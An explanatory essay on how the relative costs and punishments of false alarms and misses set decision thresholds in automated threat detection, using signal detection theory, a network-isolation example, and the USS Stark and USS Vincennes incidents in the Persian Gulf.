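# Punishing action and inaction unequally: false alarms and misses in automated threat response

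## How costs and punishments set the point at which one acts

In automated threat response, a machine detects a possible attack and either acts on it or prompts a person to act. Examples include air-defence missiles, intrusion detection on computer networks and emergency braking in cars, and AI companies now run something similar on their users' conversations. These systems can make two kinds of error. A false positive treats something harmless as a threat, while a false negative, or miss, treats a real threat as harmless. As long as the evidence is imperfect, no system can eliminate both, and moving the point of action to make one rarer makes the other more common.

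False alarms and misses seldom have equal consequences for the people who make them. One error may end a career while the other is never discovered, and this affects both what operators do and how designers set their machines. In 1987, two missiles hit the American frigate USS Stark, which had not fired at the aircraft that launched them. The next year, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner. Determining whether punishing one error causes the other requires some decision theory first, then some psychology and history.

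### An alarm in the Arctic

In the early 1950s the US Air Force wanted three to six hours' warning of Soviet bombers coming over the Arctic. It decided to build the Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of radars across northern Alaska and Canada, with about ten people at each station where an ordinary radar station needed several hundred. Ten people with other work to do could not watch a screen all day, and people are unreliable at spotting something that almost never appears. F. Robert Naka, an engineer at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, therefore developed an automatic alarm. Current from the radar receiver moved the needle of a meter, and a second needle, adjustable by hand, marked the threshold. When the moving needle touched the second one, a circuit closed and a bell rang (Naka and Ward, 2000, *Distant Early Warning Line Radars*).

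If there was a bomber, the bell either rang (a hit) or stayed silent (a miss). If there was none, it either rang (a false positive, which radar engineers call a false alarm) or stayed silent (a correct rejection). The position of the fixed needle determined how often each of these four outcomes occurred. Naka's procedure aimed at one false alarm a day. The equipment made 1,728,000 yes-or-no decisions a day, so the chance of a false alarm on each had to be about six in ten million. With the needle set that high, a single sweep of the antenna would still detect a B-29 bomber at 70 nautical miles nine times out of ten. Conventional air-defence radars gave a false alarm every ten seconds, or thousands a day. They could run at this rate because a false alarm did little harm when operators were already sitting at the screen and could tell from the next few sweeps whether a blip was real.

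Crews in the Arctic disliked the alarm bell. Birds and bush pilots kept setting off the small radars that filled gaps in the line, and the Air Force phased those radars out after a few years. The stations turned off the alarms on the main search radars. Naka and Ward think this was most likely because operators had trouble tuning a delicate oscillator. Since Soviet bombers never came, false alarms were the only errors that crews could have noticed outside test flights.

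### Two curves and a cut-off

Signal detection theory, which underlies such alarms, also came out of radar. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) recounts that researchers studied the rates of hits and false alarms at different thresholds during the Second World War. The full treatment followed in the 1950s at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group, where, according to Acoustics Today (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers on ideal detectors. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) asked how an observer who sees a fluctuating voltage should decide whether it comes from noise alone or from a signal plus noise. Psychologists soon applied the answer to hearing and vision, and radiologists to X-rays.

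Signal detection theory reduces the evidence in each case to one number, x. The values of x for harmless cases form a bell curve. The values for threats form a second bell curve, usually assumed to have the same width but centred on a higher value. The curves overlap, so some values of x can come from either kind of case. Discriminability, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two centres divided by the standard deviation of the curves. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide, and x cannot help distinguish threats from harmless cases. The threshold is the value of x above which every case is treated as a threat. The base rate, p, is the share of all cases that are real threats.

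Moving the threshold does not change d′. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) illustrate this with breast cancer in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*. In their example, a radiologist who calls for further tests whenever the probability of cancer reaches 5% catches 80 of every 100 cancers and sends 20 of every 100 healthy women for tests. Lowering the threshold to 2% catches 95 of every 100 cancers but sends 50 of every 100 healthy women for tests. The X-rays distinguish the two groups equally well at both thresholds.

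One can check that last point from the figures. If 80% of the cancer curve lies to the right of the cut-off, the cut-off sits 0.84 standard deviations below that curve's centre, and if 20% of the healthy curve lies to the right, it sits 0.84 above the healthy centre. The centres are therefore 1.68 standard deviations apart. The same calculation for the lenient threshold gives 1.64, practically the same d′. The calculation needs both rates, so an investigator who has a record of the misses but not of the false positives cannot tell a strict threshold from a poor sensor, even though the first calls for moving the threshold and the second for better evidence.

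### Where the threshold belongs

Take a single case. After looking at the evidence, the operator puts the probability of a real threat at P. Write C_FP for the cost of a false positive and C_FN for the cost of a miss. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − P) × C_FP, and holding back has an expected cost of P × C_FN. Acting is the better choice when its expected cost is no higher, which rearranges to:

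act if P ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors are equally bad, the operator should act when the probability of a threat reaches 50%. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1/51, just under 2%, and an operator who follows the rule will usually find that there was no threat. Elkan (2001) derives the rule for computer classifiers in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and gives the example of a bank, for which it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

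Both costs are net figures, meaning how much more the wrong decision costs than the right one, given the true state of the case. Suppose that cutting a computer off from its network costs one unit in lost work whether or not there is an intruder on it, and that an intruder left alone does 51 units of damage. Then C_FP is 1 and C_FN is 50. People easily get this wrong. Elkan discusses a published cost table for German loan applicants that charges the bank 1 for refusing a good borrower and nothing for refusing a bad one, although the bank keeps its money in both cases.

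Costs can also vary from case to case, and the threshold should vary with them. If isolating a busy server costs 20 units instead of 1, and the intruder would do the same net damage, the threshold rises from 2% to 29%.

P itself depends on how common threats are. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a threat after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio L, which measures how much more often such evidence turns up with threats than with harmless cases. Putting this into the rule gives its second form:

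act if L ≥ β, where β = ((1 − p)/p) × (C_FP/C_FN)

With two bell curves of equal width, L rises steadily with x; if one measures x in standard deviations from the centre of the harmless curve, L = exp(d′x − d′²/2). Setting this equal to β and solving for x gives the cut-off:

x = d′/2 + ln β / d′

The first term is the midpoint between the curves, and the second shifts the cut-off away from it. *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy's handbook chapter for psychologists, derives the formula for an observer in an experiment. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) applies it to a regulator deciding whether to stop a new technology.

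Because ln β is a sum of two logarithms, the base rate and the costs affect the cut-off separately, often in opposite directions. Landy gives the example of an airport baggage screener. Bombs are extremely rare, which favors a strict threshold, but a missed bomb is a disaster, while a needless search only annoys a passenger, which favors a lenient one. The correct setting balances two very large numbers, and Landy cites evidence that people are bad at finding it when threats make up far more or far less than half of all cases.

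A designer cannot set the threshold without considering the base rate, a point that Kaivanto and Steel (2019) make against philosophers of science who discuss only the costs of error. Ignoring the base rate also causes mistakes in software. Because attacks are scarce in ordinary data, a developer may train a detector on a file in which half the examples are attacks. On a network where 1% of alarms are real, a score of 50% from that detector then corresponds to a true probability of about 1%. Elkan gives the formula for the correction. If a miss is 50 times as costly as a false alarm, the operator should act when the uncorrected score reaches about 66%, which corresponds to a true probability of only 2%.

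Many developers grade a detector on accuracy, the share of cases it gets right, without deciding how bad each kind of error is. Flores and colleagues prove that this treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. In their example, a court that optimised for accuracy would have to regard wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally undesirable. They also used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024, and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.

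### What the decider stands to lose

So far C has stood for the harm an error does to everyone. The person who sets the threshold, or who sits at the console, may feel something rather different. A simple model of that person's own cost, K, for either kind of error is:

K = aC + qS

Here a is how much the decider cares about the social cost C, with a = 1 for someone who feels it in full. Visibility, q, is the chance that somebody discovers the error and traces it to the decider. The sanction, S, is the resulting penalty, such as dismissal, a lawsuit or bad publicity. A decider guided by these costs acts when P reaches K_FP/(K_FP + K_FN).

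Decision analysts have encountered the qS term in practice. Kaivanto and Kwon (2015), in *The Precautionary Principle as a Heuristic Patch*, describe a 1972 study of whether the US government should seed hurricanes with silver iodide to weaken them. Damage from an unseeded hurricane is a natural disaster, but a government that seeds the storm becomes morally, politically and perhaps legally responsible for losses among people the storm would otherwise have spared. The analysts had to add a "government responsibility cost" to seeding, but no comparable cost to leaving the storm alone.

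Only the ratio of the two costs matters for the threshold. The decider will therefore act at the right point whenever K_FP/K_FN equals C_FP/C_FN. If one writes out both K's and cross-multiplies, the terms in a cancel and what remains is a condition on the sanctions:

(q_FP × S_FP) / (q_FN × S_FN) = C_FP / C_FN

The expected sanction for each error should be proportional to the harm that error does. If a miss does 50 times the harm of a false positive, it should carry 50 times the expected sanction. If only 30% of misses are discovered, compared with 90% of false positives, the sanction for a discovered miss has to be 150 times that for a discovered false positive. Having no sanctions also satisfies this condition, as long as the decider cares about the harm to some degree. People may then put less effort into judging each case, an effect the model leaves out.

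An employer can dismiss a person only once, which limits how severely it can punish a miss. Where a miss is thousands of times worse than a false positive, the employer can keep the punishments proportionate only by punishing false positives very lightly.

### Ten thousand alarms

Suppose that security software monitors a company's computers and can cut a suspicious one off from the network without human approval. It raises 10,000 alarms, of which 100 (1%) are real intrusions and 9,900 are harmless. Let d′ be 2, and let a needless isolation cost one unit and a miss 50.

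The low base rate adds ln 99 = 4.60 to ln β and the cost of a miss subtracts ln 50 = 3.91, so ln β is 0.68 and the best cut-off is 1 + 0.34 = 1.34. About 9% of the harmless curve and 75% of the threat curve lie to the right of that point. The table gives the results for this setting and for deciders who face a different cost ratio between the two errors. The social cost is the extra cost compared with making every decision correctly, and it is always calculated at the true ratio of 50. The totals use unrounded figures.

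| Cost of a miss as the decider feels it (false positive = 1) | Isolates when the probability reaches | Misses | False positives | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90 | 5 | 4,520 |
| 5 | 17% | 69 | 63 | 3,510 |
| 50 (the true ratio) | 2% | 25 | 890 | 2,165 |
| 500 | 0.2% | 4 | 4,200 | 4,380 |
| Never isolates | – | 100 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Always isolates | – | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

A felt ratio of 500 can arise at an ordinary company. Suppose the decider cares about a tenth of the social cost (a = 0.1), so that a false positive weighs 0.1 and a miss weighs 5. Suppose also that the company has a 90% chance of tracing a breach to the decider, imposes a sanction of 50 when it does, and doesn't penalize needless isolations. K_FN is then 5 + 45 = 50, while K_FP is 0.1. The company has almost no breaches but isolates 4,200 working computers because of false alarms, at twice the social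 cost of the best setting. By its own reckoning, it would be nearly as well off with isolation switched off.

The opposite ratio comes about just as easily. A manager whose laptop drops off the network during a meeting complains at once, while an intruder may go undetected for months, and nobody will connect the theft with a dismissed alarm. If false positives have a visibility of 90% and a sanction of only 1, and misses are never traced, then K_FP is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1 and K_FN is 5. This sanction is one-fiftieth the size of the one in the previous example, but it is now enough to let 69 of the 100 intrusions through.

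Equal punishments would be even worse. If both errors carry an expected sanction of 10, the same decider weighs a false positive at 10.1 and a miss at 15, acts only when the probability of an intrusion reaches 40%, and misses 86 of the 100 intrusions.

Smaller distortions matter much less, because the cost curve is rather flat near its lowest point. If the first decider faces the same harsh penalty for misses but cares fully about the social cost (a = 1), the felt ratio is 95 instead of 500, and the social cost is about 2,340, only 8% above the minimum. Unequal penalties therefore do most of their harm when deciders have little other reason to care about the social cost.

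Better evidence also lowers the social cost. At the best threshold, the cost is about 4,035 when d′ is 1, 2,165 when it is 2 and 925 when it is 3. With the distorted ratio of 500, it rises to 8,685, 4,380 and 1,770 respectively. A better sensor reduces both false alarms and misses, which no change of threshold can do. In this example, a sensor with a d′ of 3 has a lower social cost under the distorted ratio than a sensor with a d′ of 2 at its best threshold. Distortion also does more harm when the evidence is poor. A tenfold error in the felt ratio moves the cut-off by ln 10/d′, which is 2.3 standard deviations when d′ is 1 and 0.8 when it is 3.

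Even at the best possible setting in the example, the software lets 25 intrusions through. An investigator who finds one of them therefore learns almost nothing about whether the threshold was wrong, but punishing somebody for it still moves the threshold.

### Always acting and never acting

Some combinations of costs make the evidence irrelevant. In the simplest example, given by Elkan, treating a harmless case as a threat costs no more than leaving it alone, and a miss costs something, so the best policy is to treat every case as a threat. In the sanction model, this describes a contractor who is liable for breaches, pays nothing for outages and does not care about them (a = 0). Such a contractor should isolate every computer that raises an alarm and has no reason to read the alarms. If such a contractor were instead liable only for outages, it should isolate none.

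Unless a cost is zero, the best cut-off in the bell-curve model reaches "always act" or "never act" only if a cost is infinite. Kaivanto shows that with finite costs the cut-off can come as close as one likes to either extreme, but some conceivable piece of evidence would still change the decision. People sometimes reason as if a cost were infinite, treating some value as beyond any trade. A policy that no intrusion is ever acceptable, however much work is lost, has this form, and anyone who follows it to the letter must isolate everything.

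How close a decider comes to the extreme depends heavily on d′. In the computer example, a decider with d′ = 2 would have to feel that a miss was about 77,000 times as bad as a false positive before isolating 99% of the harmless machines. With d′ = 0.5, a ratio of about 360 is enough. At d′ = 0, the evidence has no effect, so the decision depends only on the base rate and the costs. Since β is 1.98 at the true costs, the right policy is then never to isolate. A decider who feels a ratio of 500 has a β of 0.198 and isolates all 10,000 machines. Kaivanto uses this case to explain polarised arguments about regulation. On this account, when the public no longer trusts the science, the effective d′ is zero, and each side's view of the costs leads it to support either a ban or no restrictions.

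### Acts, omissions and false positives

The distinction between false positives and misses is separate from the one between errors of commission and omission, although in air defence a false positive usually means that somebody fired and a miss means that nobody did. Whether an error is a false positive or a miss depends on how the decider judged the threat, while commission and omission depend on the default. Commission is harm that follows from doing something, and omission is harm that follows from not doing something one could have done. Swets and colleagues touch on this when they remark that one can frame a diagnostic question as a choice between action and no action instead of between the presence and absence of a condition.

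A parole board can miss a threat by acting and raise a false alarm by seeming to do nothing. In another article, Swets, Dawes and Monahan list among their diagnostic decisions a board's choice whether to release a potentially violent criminal. The threat here is that the prisoner will commit violence. If the board releases someone who then attacks a stranger, its action is a false negative, because it treated a real threat as harmless. If it refuses to release someone who would have lived quietly, it has made a false positive, though this looks like inaction because the prisoner stays where he was. That error also goes undetected, since nobody finds out how he would have behaved outside. This problem is known as one-sided feedback and is clearest in bail courts.

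People tend to blame acts more than omissions, and so does the law. Kaivanto and Kwon note that under common law one is liable for harm one causes but generally not for harm one merely fails to prevent, so a bystander may watch a child drown without legal consequence. They treat omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal or greater harm from not acting, as a distortion of the felt costs in the threshold formula. This bias can raise or lower the threshold, depending on what people see as the act. People outside an industry see the launch of a new pesticide as the act, so they give extra weight to the harm of wrongly allowing it and require less evidence for a ban. People inside the industry see new products as normal and the ban as the act, so they require more evidence.

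Punishing harmful acts more severely than harmful omissions makes a gunner slower to fire, which produces more misses. The same rule makes a parole board slower to release prisoners, which produces more false positives because more harmless people stay in prison. With a machine, the designer often chooses which option counts as doing nothing. Software that leaves computers connected until it finds a reason to isolate them makes isolation the act that someone must answer for. A network that quarantines every new device until an administrator clears it puts the administrator in the parole board's position, because each release is recorded under the administrator's name while harmless devices left in quarantine go unrecorded.

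## Two American warships in the Persian Gulf, 1987 and 1988

Rules of engagement are orders that say when armed forces may or must use force. Governments use them to tell captains, who may have only a minute or two to decide, how to weigh false alarms against misses. In the 1980s the American peacetime rules allowed force in self-defence on two grounds. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against a ship, an aircraft or a unit. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, which a commander has to infer from the other side's actions. A captain who waits for a hostile act will seldom fire on anything harmless, but the ship may not survive the first missile. Acting on hostile intent allows the captain to fire first, but sometimes the target will be harmless.

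Hays Parks, who wrote about the rules of engagement for the U.S. Naval Institute in 1989, argued that no document could define hostile intent closely enough to replace a commander's judgement. He compared the problem to police officers' use of deadly force. The only clear threshold is an opponent firing first. Permission to shoot also does not oblige anyone to shoot. On the first day of an exercise off Libya in 1981, American fighters made about 30 intercepts against more than 100 Libyan aircraft. Parks judged that every Libyan aircraft showed hostile intent, but the Americans held their fire.

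In May 1987, the rules for American ships in the Persian Gulf gave a commander "not only the right, but also the responsibility" to protect his unit, and added, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack," according to the record of a naval inquiry that the U.S. Navy (2018) made available. Such a duty removes much of the leniency that omissions usually receive, because a captain who lets a real attacker through has failed to do what his orders required. Under the same rules, before firing, the ship was to ask an approaching aircraft by radio for its identity and intentions, then warn it that it was running into danger, and use stronger signals if it still did not answer.

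### Eleven minutes on USS Stark

Iraq and Iran had been at war since 1980, and each attacked merchant ships to damage the other's trade. Iraqi pilots fired French Exocet missiles at radar contacts without identifying them. Bouchard (1988), in *Use of Naval Force in Crises*, reports that they flew over 330 anti-shipping missions in the nine months before May 1987 and hit 40 ships with Exocets. They had not attacked an American warship, although one of their missiles had struck a vessel about six miles from an American destroyer. The United States leaned towards Iraq, and Iraqi jets passed American ships daily.

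On the evening of 17 May 1987, the frigate USS Stark was patrolling the central Gulf, outside the war zones declared by Iran and Iraq. Since about eight o'clock, an American radar plane had been relaying the position of an Iraqi Mirage fighter flying south. At 8:15 the Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, stopped at the combat information centre, the room from which officers direct the ship's weapons. He told the officer in charge, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, to watch the aircraft closely. The table combines the inquiry's chronology with Michael Vlahos's 1988 account for the U.S. Naval Institute.

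| Time (pm) | Distance of the Mirage (nautical miles) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 8:58 | 70 | The Stark's own radar picks up the aircraft. Brindel has just left the bridge for his cabin. |
| 9:02 | – | Moncrief learns that the Mirage will pass within 4 miles. Its radar locks on to the ship for several seconds. |
| 9:03 | 43 | A radar operator asks to send the standard radio warning. Moncrief answers, "No, wait." |
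| 9:05 | 32.5 | The Mirage turns towards the ship. Nobody in the centre notices. |
| 9:07 | 22.5 | The pilot fires his first missile. A lookout reports a bright light, which the crew takes for a surface contact. Moncrief sees the turn, sends for the captain and orders a warning. |
| 9:08 | about 15 | The pilot fires again. The ship sends two radio warnings and arms its chaff launchers, which throw up clouds of metal strips to decoy missiles. |
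| 9:09 | 10 | The Stark locks a fire-control radar on to the aircraft. The first missile hits, and the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later. |

The first missile did not explode, but its burning propellant started a fire deep inside the ship. Thirty-seven sailors died aboard the Stark, which had not fired any weapons.

The Stark could hardly have fired in time. The weapons control officer's post was empty when the attack began, and the officer who ran to fill it had to ask the executive officer, the ship's second-in-command, to get out of the chair. A technician who operated the fire-control radar and the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that shoots down missiles, had left for the toilet at 8:50. The Phalanx stayed on standby, and the machine guns were unloaded. Brindel, the captain, believed the ship was at a higher state of readiness than his watch officers did. Another operator had silenced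 the missile alarm on his equipment because, he said later, it went off too easily and distracted him from other signals. The ship also held its course, so the missiles came in near the edge of the arc the Phalanx could cover.

Moncrief knew the aircraft's nationality and type, and knew that it could fire an Exocet from 38 miles, so a lack of information was not the Stark's main problem. According to the U.S. Navy's record, he gave "little or no credence" to the idea that it would attack, and his team was preparing to collect data for the routine report that followed any such encounter. His view was understandable, because after more than 330 missions without an attack on an American ship, the chance that this flight would be the first looked tiny. That was a fair reason not to fire a missile at 43 miles, but it did not justify withholding a radio call. By the threshold formula, a step that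 does almost no harm when it is mistaken is worth taking at almost any probability of attack. Four minutes before the first launch, the operator had offered to send the warning, and arming the chaff launchers took about 45 seconds.

Three days earlier, the crew of another ship, the destroyer USS Coontz, had taken these simple steps. When an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles, they asked the pilot to identify himself. While waiting for an answer, they turned the ship broadside to bring its weapons to bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The pilot never turned towards the ship.

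Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the inquiry, concluded that the rules had been sufficient. In passages that Bouchard quotes, Sharp found that the Stark could have warned the aircraft in good time and, if the pilot ignored the warning, defended itself without taking the first hit. He also found that Brindel had "failed to provide combat-oriented leadership". The Navy reprimanded Brindel and Moncrief in July 1987 but did not court-martial them, and both left the service.

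Vlahos doubted that written rules were the whole explanation. "Authority, however, does not equal expectation," he wrote. Before the attack, the American command in the Gulf worried mainly about mines and political incidents, and shooting down a friendly Iraqi jet would have been a serious political incident. He thought the briefings given to crews may have encouraged a general restraint that slowed even their recognition of a threat. If so, the Stark's officers had learned from their command to fear a false alarm more than a miss, even though their orders made a miss a breach of duty. The evidence for this is circumstantial, and restraint about firing does not explain the empty chair or the missing technician.

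### The orders that followed

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, revised the rules after the attack. According to Bouchard, ships now had to issue warnings and take defensive measures at longer ranges, and to treat every approaching aircraft as potentially hostile. In an endorsement to Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote that the revision came "as a result of the STARK incident" and clarified what commanders could do once an aircraft or ship showed hostile intent. It stressed that they did not have to wait to be shot at and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their units and people.

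In Sharp's reading, captains had always had this authority, so the revision changed what was expected of them more than what they were allowed to do. Captains could also tell from it which error the Navy had in mind. Earlier warnings would have been sensible however the Navy weighed the two errors, because they help prevent both. They give a harmless pilot more time to answer and a captain more time to deal with one who doesn't. Treating every approaching aircraft as potentially hostile, by contrast, puts the burden of proof on the pilot.

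In September 1987 the United States reissued a notice to pilots, telling them to be ready to identify themselves on specified radio frequencies and warning that failing to answer could put them at risk. Few airlines changed their routes. Iraqi pilots kept shooting at radar contacts, and Bouchard reports that some turned away only seconds before American ships would have shot them down. In April 1988, during a day of fighting between American and Iranian forces, USS Wainwright fired missiles at and damaged an Iranian F-4 fighter that had ignored repeated warnings and kept approaching.

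The same month, President Reagan allowed American ships to engage Iranian warships that were attacking neutral merchant vessels. Samuel Cox, the Navy's director of history, calls this an even more aggressive expansion of the rules (Cox 2018, in *The Fog of War*). The change concerned ships rather than aircraft, but it drew the Americans further into the surrounding fighting.

False positives had consequences in this period. On 8 June 1988, USS Halyburton repeatedly challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as the warship directed and nearly collided with another civilian aircraft. Air traffic controllers in Dubai formally protested, and the American embassy sent a letter of apology.

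### Seven minutes on USS Vincennes

USS Vincennes was a cruiser with the Aegis system, which combined the Navy's most powerful air-defence radar with computers and missiles. It arrived in the Gulf at the end of May 1988, chiefly to protect shipping against Iranian Silkworm missiles. Over the following weeks, American intelligence reported that Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and warned of a possible attack over the weekend of 4 July.

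On the morning of 3 July, a helicopter from the Vincennes reported that Iranian gunboats had fired at it. Captain Will Rogers took his ship north at high speed and crossed into Iranian territorial waters. At 9:43 he opened fire on the boats with permission from the task force commander, who did not know where the cruiser was. Four minutes later, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes behind schedule, on a course that led over the battle.

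The crew of the Vincennes took the airliner for a fighter almost at once. An aircraft's transponder answers radio queries with a code. Airliners and military aircraft both answer in what the Navy called Mode III, but only military aircraft answer in Mode II. When an operator queried the new contact, he received a single Mode II reply, with a code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. He had set his equipment to receive replies from the distance of the airfield, and the setting did not change as the airliner flew away. Unusual atmospheric conditions were carrying signals a long way that morning, and the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The airliner was sending a correct civilian code the whole time.

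The operator announced an F-14, and the crew kept that identification. An officer had a sailor check the airline schedule, but the room was dark, the times had to be adjusted for a time-zone difference and a late departure, and the sailor found no matching flight. Another officer warned Rogers that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. The ship sent seven radio warnings on the military distress frequency and three on the international one, but none on air traffic control frequencies. Nobody answered, probably because the pilot was busy talking to controllers. According to a Navy report later given to an investigation for the International Civil Aviation Organization, only one transmission, sent by another ship 40 seconds before the launch, was too clear to be mistaken for a message to someone else.

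Then the crew came to believe the aircraft was diving at them. The sailor who coordinated tactical information called out falling altitudes over an internal voice circuit, shouting by the end, while his own display showed the aircraft climbing. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats had a display that also showed the climb, but he did not look at it. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of the men who made the reports. The large screens Rogers used could not show altitude in real time. Fogarty's medical advisers suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, meaning that people who are certain an attack is under way may misread information that does not fit.

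A rival explanation is that the crew confused the airliner with another aircraft. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the track number 4474. USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, had numbered it 4131, and when the two ships' computers compared their data they kept 4131. The system then gave 4474 to an American jet over the Gulf of Oman. In Cox's account, Rogers asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the American jet. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, compared witnesses' recollections with the ship's recorded data and also concluded that the crew had confused two aircraft, which she considered more important than stress.

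David Evans rejected the theory in a 1993 article for the U.S. Naval Institute. He pointed out that, by Rogers's own account, the old number reappeared when the airliner was 20 miles away, and Rogers had already announced that he would shoot. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Rogers did not shoot at 20 miles, and what he heard after that could still have affected his decision.

General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, put the time from first detection to the decision to fire at seven minutes and five seconds. Rogers knew of the aircraft for about the last four minutes, and for much of that time he was directing a gun battle in which one of his two main guns had jammed. He told his superiors that he would engage at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away, and they agreed, provided he warned it first. He held fire at 20 miles because the supposed fighter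 was emitting no radar signals. The reports of a descent came in the last half-minute or so before he fired. Two missiles hit the airliner eight miles from the ship at 13,500 feet, killing all 290 people on board.

### A withdrawn letter

The first official account repeated the crew's mistakes. Crowe told the public that the aircraft had been flying at over 500 miles an hour, diving, and outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared these statements with the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry, which concluded that the airliner had been flying more slowly, climbing, and inside the corridor.

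Even so, Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action. He judged that Rogers had acted prudently, given the information he used, the time he had and his belief that his ship was in danger. Crist agreed but sent the air-threat adviser a non-punitive letter of censure for passing on reports without checking them. Crowe recommended cancelling the letter. He argued that such letters are meant as private lessons and stay out of an officer's record, and that public attention to the case would make this one harsher. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had the letter withdrawn, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported, and no one on the ship faced discipline. President Reagan agreed with Carlucci's actions, according to a statement in the Reagan Library (1988). Rogers stayed in command and received the Legion of Merit at the end of his tour.

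Crowe's argument about the letter has an odd result. The error was so visible that the Navy's superiors removed the only sanction there was.

Crowe and Carlucci did act on the information failures. Crowe wanted the Aegis screens to show whether a contact was climbing or descending, and he wanted officers to confirm any report that changed their assessment of a contact just as the captain was about to fire. Carlucci promised changes to the displays. Better displays could reduce both false alarms and misses, unlike the instruction to treat every approaching aircraft as potentially hostile.

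### Did the first error cause the second?

Fogarty's inquiry gives the most direct evidence that the Stark incident influenced the decision to fire. In a passage that Parks quotes, the inquiry listed "the thought of the Stark incident" among the human factors behind the decision. Crowe wrote that every ship arriving in the Gulf learned of its responsibility to defend itself "in a forehanded manner". He also held that Rogers had every right to connect the aircraft with the gunboats "until proved otherwise", and that "the proof never came". The Joint Chiefs had set this burden of proof after the Stark incident. An unarmed aircraft could meet it only by answering a radio call that its pilot may not have heard.

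This evidence shows that the attack on the Stark influenced those aboard the Vincennes, but not that the punishment of the Stark's officers did. A captain who thought of the Stark in July 1988 could have been thinking of two ruined careers, the new orders, or 37 dead sailors. The testimony that Crist quotes is about trust in shipmates and lack of time, not reprimands. Rogers and his crew were also aboard the ship they were defending, and the prospect of a reprimand adds little reason to avoid a miss for someone who expects the miss to kill him. For an official who decides about other people's safety from a desk, by contrast, dismissal may be the worst that can happen.

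Crowe and Crist disagreed about how much the crew's mistakes mattered. Crowe argued that none of them was critical. If nobody had called the aircraft an F-14, he wrote, it would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have been obliged to treat it in the same way. He meant this as a defence, but if he was right, accurate readings would not have saved the airliner, and the threshold for firing was so low that any aircraft approaching in silence during a battle was likely to be shot down. Crist thought that the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal", which would make the disaster mainly a failure of information.

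Rogers's conduct supports Crist's view. He held his fire at 20 miles because one piece of evidence did not fit, so evidence could still change his mind. By the time he fired, he had heard that an Iranian fighter was diving at him and gaining speed. A much more cautious captain who believed the same reports might well have fired too.

The F-14 label could greatly lower how sure a captain needed to be before firing, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that he counts all lives equally and expects a successful attack to kill 37 people, as on the Stark. If the only harmless explanation for the contact is an airliner with 290 people aboard, then by the threshold formula he should be at least 89% sure of an attack before he fires. If the harmless explanation is a fighter on patrol with a crew of two, 5% is enough. The mistaken transponder reading therefore made an attack seem more likely and firing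 in error seem far less deadly. A captain who counts only his own crew will fire on the slightest suspicion in either case, and Fogarty describes defending the ship as a captain's primary responsibility under the rules.

USS Sides is the closest comparison. Its captain, David Carlson, was in the same waters under the same rules, and he also received the contact labelled as an F-14. The Sides warned the aircraft by radio and illuminated it with missile radar, which normally made Iranian military aircraft turn for home. This one flew on. Carlson told Evans that he then judged it no threat because it was climbing and slow, gave off no radar signals and was well within range of American missiles. No F-14 had attacked a ship there before. By his own account, Carlson was still thinking of it as an F-14, and his electronics specialists recognised the civilian code at about the moment the Vincennes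 fired. Cox, however, says that Carlson took it for a civilian airliner.

The new rules therefore did not require a captain to fire on this aircraft, even if he believed it was a fighter. But Carlson was in an easier position than Rogers, because the contact was flying towards the Vincennes, his own ship was not in a gun battle, and he had correct altitudes. The available evidence could support his judgement under the revised rules, but he might have judged differently in Rogers's place with Rogers's reports.

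Rogers had also caused some of his own difficulties. A month earlier, officers on the Sides had objected when he crowded an Iranian frigate that was lawfully searching a merchant ship, and headquarters ordered him to back off. Sailors on the Sides nicknamed his ship "Robocruiser". On 3 July he spent half an hour steaming at high speed towards Iranian boats. According to Evans's reconstruction from the ship's data, the boats turned towards him only after he had permission to fire. A slower approach would have given him more time to identify what was in the air. The attack on the Stark does not easily explain his behaviour, since other captains had served under the same orders and had not behaved this way. On 2 July, USS Halsey had warned off Iranian aircraft near the same strait without shooting at them.

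The evidence therefore does not fully support the claim that punishing the Stark's officers caused the shootdown of Flight 655. The Navy's response to the Stark lowered the threshold for firing, mostly through orders and expectations, which made such a mistake more likely. The shootdown also depended on a false transponder reading, a false altitude and a captain who had hurried into a fight.

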